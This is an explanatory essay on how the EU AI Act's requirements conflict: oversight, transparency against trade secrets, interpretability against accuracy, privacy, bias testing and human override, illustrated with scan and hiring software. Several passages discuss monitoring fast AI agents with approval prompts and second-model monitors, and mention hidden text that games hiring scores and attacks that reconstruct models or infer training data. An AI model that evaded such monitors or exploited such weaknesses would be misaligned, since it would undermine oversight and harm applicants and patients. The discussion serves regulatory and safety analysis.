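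In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest employee takes the blame and protects the company and its technology.

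The operator was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly. Watching a machine that almost always works is tedious, and research on pilots had established decades earlier that people doing it become less attentive. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The AI Act is better in this respect because it places duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual employee, but it doesn't prevent national prosecutors from charging that employee after a death.

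### AI agents that act faster than people can review

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, often without waiting for approval. Suppose an employer uses an agent that sends job applicants 1,200 rejections an hour. A recruiter who needs three minutes to check each one can check 20 an hour, so the employer would need 60 recruiters to check every rejection, and few employers would buy the agent if it required that many.

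A stop button is only a partial solution. If the agent develops a fault and a recruiter takes ten minutes to notice and stop it, it will have sent rejections to 200 more applicants. The damage depends on the agent's speed multiplied by people's reaction time, and providers are increasing agents' speed much faster than anyone can shorten reaction times.

Without slowing the agent down, the employer can hold every rejection for 24 hours so that recruiters can check some of them before the applicants hear anything. Baum and Laux argue that the important thing is whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect, not how much time passes. The agent produces 9,600 rejections in an eight-hour day, and a 2% sample of 192 would take nearly ten hours to check, enough work for two recruiters. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, the sample would contain about ten of the wrong ones, but if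 only one in 1,000 were wrong, the recruiters would most likely find none.

Even with holding and sampling, the agent decides 98% of the rejections alone, so the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would still apply to them.

Baum and Laux describe "anticipatory" oversight for actions that nobody can delay, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them after seeing how it behaves. For example, a driver can't review an automatic emergency brake's decision to brake, but someone can adjust how sensitive the brake is. An employer could similarly forbid its agent to reject anyone over a certain score, or make it stop after an unusual number of rejections. It could require approval only for actions hard to undo, such as deleting an applicant's file.

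Requiring approval for selected actions works only if people still read the requests. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which could be sensible, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

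Providers can also use a second AI system to monitor the first and alert a person. The monitor keeps up with the agent but may miss the same errors, especially if both run on the same underlying model. Someone therefore has to test the monitor on known errors.

Article 14 probably allows all of these arrangements, because overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The draft standard's clause on infeasible real-time intervention supports this reading. But a provider should not be able to use either provision to claim that its agent is too fast to oversee when it could have made the agent wait. Waiting would defeat the purpose of a brake, but a job applicant loses very little if a rejection arrives a day later.

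## Where the requirements conflict

The maker of the lung-scan software can't work through the requirements one at a time, because a measure that helps meet one can make another harder to meet. A more detailed log makes missed cancers easier to find but stores more data about every patient. Article 9(4) of the AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to reduce risks while "achieving an appropriate balance in implementing the measures to fulfil those requirements".

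The article ranks no requirement above another, which makes sense for a law that covers both lifts and loan decisions. A lift passenger wants the doors to stop in time and rarely asks why they did, whereas a refused borrower can do little without knowing the reasons. Providers can balance the requirements by choosing a design that is slightly less explainable but detects slightly more, as long as it still meets every requirement.

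The balance also covers only the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems. Data protection law still applies, with narrow exceptions listed in the amended Article 2(7). When a requirement conflicts with the GDPR, the provider has to find a design that satisfies both.

### Disclosure against trade secrets and security

A provider's technical documentation would interest its competitors because it describes where the training data came from and how the developers built the model. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) therefore requires authorities, notified bodies and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Police forces that develop their own high-risk systems can keep the documentation on their premises, where inspectors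 with security clearance may read it.

The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives trustful cooperation between authorities as a reason for these confidentiality rules. They should also make companies more candid, since a provider that expected its file to leak would write as little in it as possible.

Authorities can still obtain information that companies keep secret. Under Article 74 they can demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them. The European Union protects business secrets when a company under investigation asks to see the AI Office's file, but the office may still use whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

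*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the rules for general-purpose models generally restrict more sensitive information to a narrower audience, under stricter confidentiality. This works well as long as that audience is competent, but if the authority overlooks a problem, nobody else has the documents to find it.

The harder disputes are about what information deployers receive. Article 13 has no exception for trade secrets, so the maker of the scan software can't withhold the software's sensitivity for older patients on the grounds that a competitor might use the figure in an advertisement. Companies can obstruct transparency duties by claiming that basic functions of a system are proprietary, according to a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs. The EU Court has already ruled that secrecy can't justify a blanket refusal to give individuals an explanation.

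Companies have some reason to worry, because explanations can reveal the model itself. Suppose a bank calculates a score by multiplying each of 20 items of data by a weight, then adding up the results and a constant. Someone who sees only the scores needs 21 well-chosen applications to work out the model. If the bank also reports how much the score would change per unit of each item, one application is enough, because those figures are the 20 weights and the constant can be calculated from the score. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that explanations of this kind also quickly reveal simple neural networks. A bank can reduce the risk by explaining only real decisions, rounding the figures and limiting repeated applications.

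Disclosure can also help attackers. The instructions for most Annex III systems go into a public database, so a company that describes in them exactly which hidden text raises an applicant's score also tells applicants how to cheat. The company can instead state that hidden text may distort scores, tell employers how to check for it, and give the details to the authority.

Spina Alì and Yu, in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, proposed borrowing solutions from the pharmaceutical sector. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes clinical reports on medicines after removing commercially confidential passages. A similar rule for AI would let researchers check test results without seeing the model, and would be reasonable, particularly for medical software.

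### Interpretable models against accuracy

Developers would have little need for post-hoc explanations if they could always choose a model that people can follow without losing accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, but her evidence comes mainly from tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning.

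One example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It uses more than 130 items of information, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well, according to Rudin. Long forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more from interpreting the results, which revealed faults in the data.

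Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed the explanation method LIME, made the opposing case earlier, in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016). They accepted that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate as other models, but considered it "often a severe limitation" to allow only interpretable ones.

Much of the later evidence concerns generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

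prediction = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(payment history) + …

A bank can print each curve, and a loan officer can read from it what an income of €2,800 contributes. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven such models with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

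Adding a separate curve for each feature can miss effects that depend on combinations of features. In the earlier loan example, a model that added the separate effects of income and payment history would put the probability of approval at 0.60 instead of 0.80. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose performance when complex combinations dominate the data, though they remain competitive on many tabular datasets, particularly small ones.

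Newer interpretable models can partly combine interpretability with accuracy. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested one such model against XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and is hard to follow. The new model closed a median of 31% of the accuracy gap between additive models and XGBoost in classification, and 37% in predicting quantities.

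A much larger gap has opened since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models learn from huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, and then make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets from the benchmark TabArena. The table shows three of these methods, and its last column gives the average amount by which the error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

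| Method | Interpretable? | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (an additive model) | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | No | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Kumo-Tabular (a foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Elo ratings measure how often one method beats another. XGBoost would beat the additive model on about 65% of datasets, though the last column suggests the margin is usually small. The foundation model would beat the additive model on about 98%. The best method's lead over XGBoost is now 598 points, up from 123 in a ranking from *TabArena* (2025), but this comparison is rough because the two rankings include different methods.

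Rudin's claim therefore still holds fairly well against the methods she had in mind, but less well against the best ones available now. An average over 51 datasets also doesn't show whether it holds for a particular bank. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, the methods had no stable ranking, and dataset characteristics didn't reliably predict which would perform best. A provider that tries one interpretable model, gets a poor result and gives up hasn't shown that interpretability requires sacrificing too much accuracy.

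With images, it is easier to find cases where interpretability reduces accuracy. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features that people recognise, such as a tumour's size and the shape of its edge, and bases its prediction only on those. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this often lowers accuracy. Developers can let the model use other information as well, but a radiologist cannot check the part of the prediction that depends on it. The paper proposes training the interpretable model with a more accurate opaque model as its teacher.

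Prototype models compare parts of an image with stored examples. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, several studies found them as accurate as opaque models, though they required more complicated designs and training. Explanations based on image parts or stored cases appear in 17 of the 22 classification studies, but in only 9 of the 52 studies on other tasks and in none of the 27 on outlining a structure in an image.

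The Act does not specify how to weigh accuracy against interpretability, so the provider decides under Articles 9(4), 13 and 15. For loans and hiring, it seems fair to expect the provider to try several interpretable models and justify choosing a more complex one. For scans, a provider can more easily defend an opaque model if a specialist can check its output against the image.

### Explanations and logs against privacy

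In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data helped train a model. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, confirming that a person's data was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack exploits the fact that models usually fit their training cases more closely than new ones.

Explanations can make the attack easier. When the input is a training case, changing it slightly often has little effect on the model's output, and some explanations report how large that effect is. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that explanations calculated from a model's gradients, which measure this sensitivity, can leak a significant amount about individual training cases. The prototype models described above can reveal even more, because they may show the radiologist a real patient's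 scan from the training data.

The average success of an attack is a poor measure of the danger to individuals. Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million were in the training data. One attack flags 60% of them but also 40% of everyone else, so only 1.5% of the people it flags were in the data. Another flags just 2% of them, but only one in 10,000 of the others. It flags 200 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so 67% of the people it flags were in the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2022) therefore argued that researchers should judge attacks by how many people they correctly identify at very low false positive rates. A provider should test its explanations in the same way.

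One defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single person noticeably changes the model. It usually lowers accuracy, and Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) found that the loss was larger for groups with little data. A provider that uses it may therefore make the software worse for patients it already serves badly. It is often simpler to restrict who can ask for explanations and how many times they can ask. For example, an outline around a tumour reveals little to outsiders if only the patient's own radiologist can see it.

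The duty to keep logs can conflict with limits on storing personal data. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. The two rules rarely clash in the first six months, because complying with the AI Act is itself a purpose. After that, the organisation must justify keeping any logs that identify people.

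If a missed tumour typically comes to light within a year and the cancer registry takes another three months to record it, a hospital using the scan software needs 15 months of logs to count missed cancers. But it could keep only a random 10% of the entries for cleared scans, in a form it can link to diagnoses, and delete or anonymise the other 84,735 entries after six months. In a normal year, the sample would contain about ten missed cancers. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would contain about 20. An alarm set at 16 missed cancers would detect that fall about 84% of the time and give a false alarm in about 5% of normal years.

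This design protects patients as a group better than it protects individual patients. If someone learns after a year that the software missed their tumour, there is a 90% chance that the log entry is gone, and the result then survives only if it is also in their medical record. A hospital should therefore put the software's result in the medical record, which national law usually requires it to keep for years. An employer has no equivalent record, so it should keep its logs at least until rejected applicants can no longer sue.

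The EDPS (2025) guidance on managing the data protection risks of AI is for EU institutions and does not affect the AI Act. Hospitals and employers have to justify their own retention periods to national data protection authorities.

### Bias testing against the protection of sensitive data

A provider needs to know people's ethnicity to measure whether its software works equally well for different ethnic groups. But Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, so testing by either is legally easier.

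Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because postcodes and schools can act as proxies for it. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of 10,000 qualified applicants, the rate could be 8% among 8,000 applicants from the majority and 18% among 2,000 from a minority.

The company might try to guess ethnicity from names. If it guesses wrong for 20% of each group, the measured rates become 8.6% and 13%, so a real difference of ten percentage points looks like about four. Guessing also doesn't avoid the legal protection of sensitive data, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive characteristic.

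The AI Act originally dealt with this in Article 10(5), which van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, analysed. In July 2026 the European Union moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it. Providers of high-risk systems may use special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet all six of these conditions:

| Condition | What the maker of the hiring tool could do |
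|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Show how far guesses from names understate the difference |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security | Replace names with codes and block copying to other projects |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls | Admit two named analysts and record each use |
| (d) No other party receives or accesses the data | Run the test on its own servers and share only totals |
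| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Delete the ethnicity data and keep the results |
| (f) Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary | Add the reasons to its GDPR records |

Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, can now use special categories of personal data on the same conditions, but this provision does not require them to look for bias. The European Union intended companies to use the new article while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

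The "strictly necessary" requirement can greatly reduce the amount of sensitive data a provider may use. Suppose an ethnic group makes up 5% of the scan software's patients and has the average rate of lung cancer. The provider needs about 200 cancers from this group to support a minimum sensitivity of 85%. Finding them takes scans from about 400,000 patients. But because sensitivity depends only on patients with cancer, the provider needs to know the ethnicity of only the 4,000 or so who have it, plus a much smaller sample of healthy patients to measure false alarms.

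Under condition (d), it is unclear whether the hospital, which has the patients' data, may pass data about ethnicity to the provider, which has the software. A safe solution is for the provider to send the hospital a test program and receive only totals back. Deletion under condition (e) means that an authority can't rerun an old test, and that a provider which retrains its software every year may have to collect the data again.

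IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* also notes that organisations could abuse the exception, and that having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove the bias. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for equality bodies, lists gaps in the data needed to measure bias as an open challenge.

Even with good data, the provider has to decide what counts as equal treatment. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises the Act for not specifying a measure of fairness. A hiring tool could select the same share of applicants from each group, or the same share of each group's qualified applicants. The results differ if one group has a higher proportion of qualified applicants. Article 4a lets a company look for bias but doesn't specify which difference it has to remove.

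### Human override against tested performance

If the provider tests the scan software alone, it measures a sensitivity of 90%. But the software doesn't decide what happens to patients. Radiologists may find tumours it missed or dismiss flags that were right, so the figure doesn't describe the care a patient receives. The share of cancers that both together miss is:

m = (1 − s) × a + s × d

Here s is the software's sensitivity, a is the share of the software's missed cancers that radiologists also miss, and d is the share of the software's correct flags that radiologists dismiss. Only the radiologists' behavior varies in the table.

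| What the radiologists do | a | d | Cancers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read cleared scans as carefully as ever and follow up every flag | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Find the remaining tumours harder and dismiss a few correct flags | 40% | 5% | 85 |
| Trust cleared scans too much and tire of false alarms | 60% | 10% | 150 |

The software alone would miss 100 cancers, and unaided radiologists would miss 200. In the last row, the hospital does better than it would without the software, but worse than if it had followed every output. Someone who knew only the 90% figure could not tell which row applied.

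This has mattered in practice with an older technology, computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms and which American hospitals used from 1998. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 screening centres and found that biopsy rates rose by about 20% at those that introduced the software, without a clear gain in cancers detected. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it. Although the software could find tumours, radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

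Article 9(6) ties testing to a system's intended purpose, which for the scan software is to help a radiologist, so the natural reading is that some tests must include radiologists. But the Act doesn't state this, and a provider could argue that Article 15 concerns the accuracy of the system alone. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain were clearer in their 2021 principles for medical devices, which focus on how people and AI perform together.

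In a suitable study, each radiologist reads the same scans with and without the software, several weeks apart and in random order. The provider needs many radiologists as well as many scans, because results from one radiologist reading 500 cancers would mostly reflect that person's skill. The study should also include the time pressure of a normal hospital.

Because radiologists have the right to override the software, its provider can never promise the combined result. The provider can report both figures in the instructions, describe who took part in the study, and ask hospitals to record overrides and later diagnoses. If a hospital's radiologists are mostly right when they overrule the software, the software's threshold may need adjusting. If they are mostly wrong, they may need more time, more training or a different screen.

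### Oversight against safer design

Provider and deployer have opposite interests when a fault is expensive to fix. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool discovers that it marks down applicants who took parental leave. Retraining the tool would cost money and delay the sale, while adding "recruiters must check every rejected applicant with a career gap" to the instructions would cost almost nothing. At three minutes per check, an employer with 1,500 such applicants a year would spend 75 hours on them. The checks may not correct the fault either, since professionals in experiments have often failed to correct discriminatory advice.

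The EU AI Act gives some support for this approach, since it lets providers leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Article 14(2) directs oversight at risks in general, and "in particular" at those that persist despite the other requirements, so it doesn't expressly forbid using people to compensate for a fault.

However, Article 9(5) puts design changes first wherever they are technically feasible, and retraining the hiring tool is plainly feasible. The recruiters' check can then deal with the remaining risks. For every oversight measure, an authority should therefore ask which design change would make it unnecessary and why the provider rejected that change. It should also ask for evidence that people with normal workloads carry out the measure successfully.

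Leaving a task to people is sometimes justified. A radiologist may know that a patient had tuberculosis, which the scan software can't detect from the image, and so is better placed to dismiss a flag caused by an old scar. If the provider needs to act quickly, it can also reasonably instruct users to check certain scans until the next version is released.

Liability law will make it harder for software companies to shift the cost of harm to others. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in scan software and a radiologist's mistake together injure a patient, the software company is still liable to the patient for all of the damage, though national law may let it recover part from the hospital. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the unfair rejection of a job applicant. A company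 that sells hiring software therefore risks less by relying on recruiters to catch the software's mistakes.

### A choice that an assessor can check

A provider that weighs one requirement against another should record the decision so that someone else can test it. The following entry concerns interpretability and accuracy in the scan software. It is based on a hypothetical case in which the company built an opaque version A and a version B that bases its score on five features radiologists use.

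> Both versions use the same underlying network and training scans, received the same tuning effort, and raise false alarms on 5% of healthy scans. On 3 February 2028, before testing, we decided to choose version B if the 95% interval ruled out more than two extra missed cancers per 100. Sixteen radiologists then read scans from 500 cancer patients with each version. They missed 40 cancers with version A and 58 with version B. The difference is 3.6 per 100, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 6.4, so we chose version A. Version A does not give radiologists the five feature scores, so we added an outline around each suspicious area and will report results by tumour size in the instructions. We will repeat the comparison for the next major version.

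The notified body can check the date of the rule, run both versions on new scans and ask whether the company made a serious attempt at version B. The last question matters because a company that prefers an opaque model can easily build a poor interpretable one for comparison. Rudin similarly objects to comparing a decision tree from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, and *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends giving both models the same underlying network and training labels.

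The rule also favours version A, because it requires evidence that version B is nearly as good. With only 500 cancers, a version B that was exactly as good would fail more often than not. A rule that chose version B unless it was clearly worse would favour B in a small test. In this example the whole interval lies above zero, so both rules lead to version A. If they had led to different versions, the assessor should have asked for a larger test.

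### Rules and open questions

The table lists the main rule for each conflict, who applies it and what the law leaves open.

| Conflict | Governing rule | Who decides | Unsettled point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure against trade secrets and security | Articles 13, 74 and 78 | Provider first, then authorities and courts | How much technical detail deployers can demand |
| Interpretable models against accuracy | Articles 9(4), 13 and 15 | Provider, checked by a notified body for some systems | How much accuracy a provider may give up for interpretability |
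| Explanations and logs against privacy | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6); GDPR, Article 5 | Provider and deployer, supervised by data protection authorities | How long to keep logs after six months |
| Bias testing against sensitive data | Article 4a; GDPR, Article 9 | Provider or deployer, supervised by data protection authorities | Whether hospitals or employers may pass the data to providers |
| Human override against tested performance | Articles 9(6), 14 and 15 | Provider, checked by a notified body for some systems | Whether tests must include the people who use the system |
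| Oversight against safer design | Articles 9(5) and 14 | Provider first, then authorities and courts | When a design change is too difficult to require |
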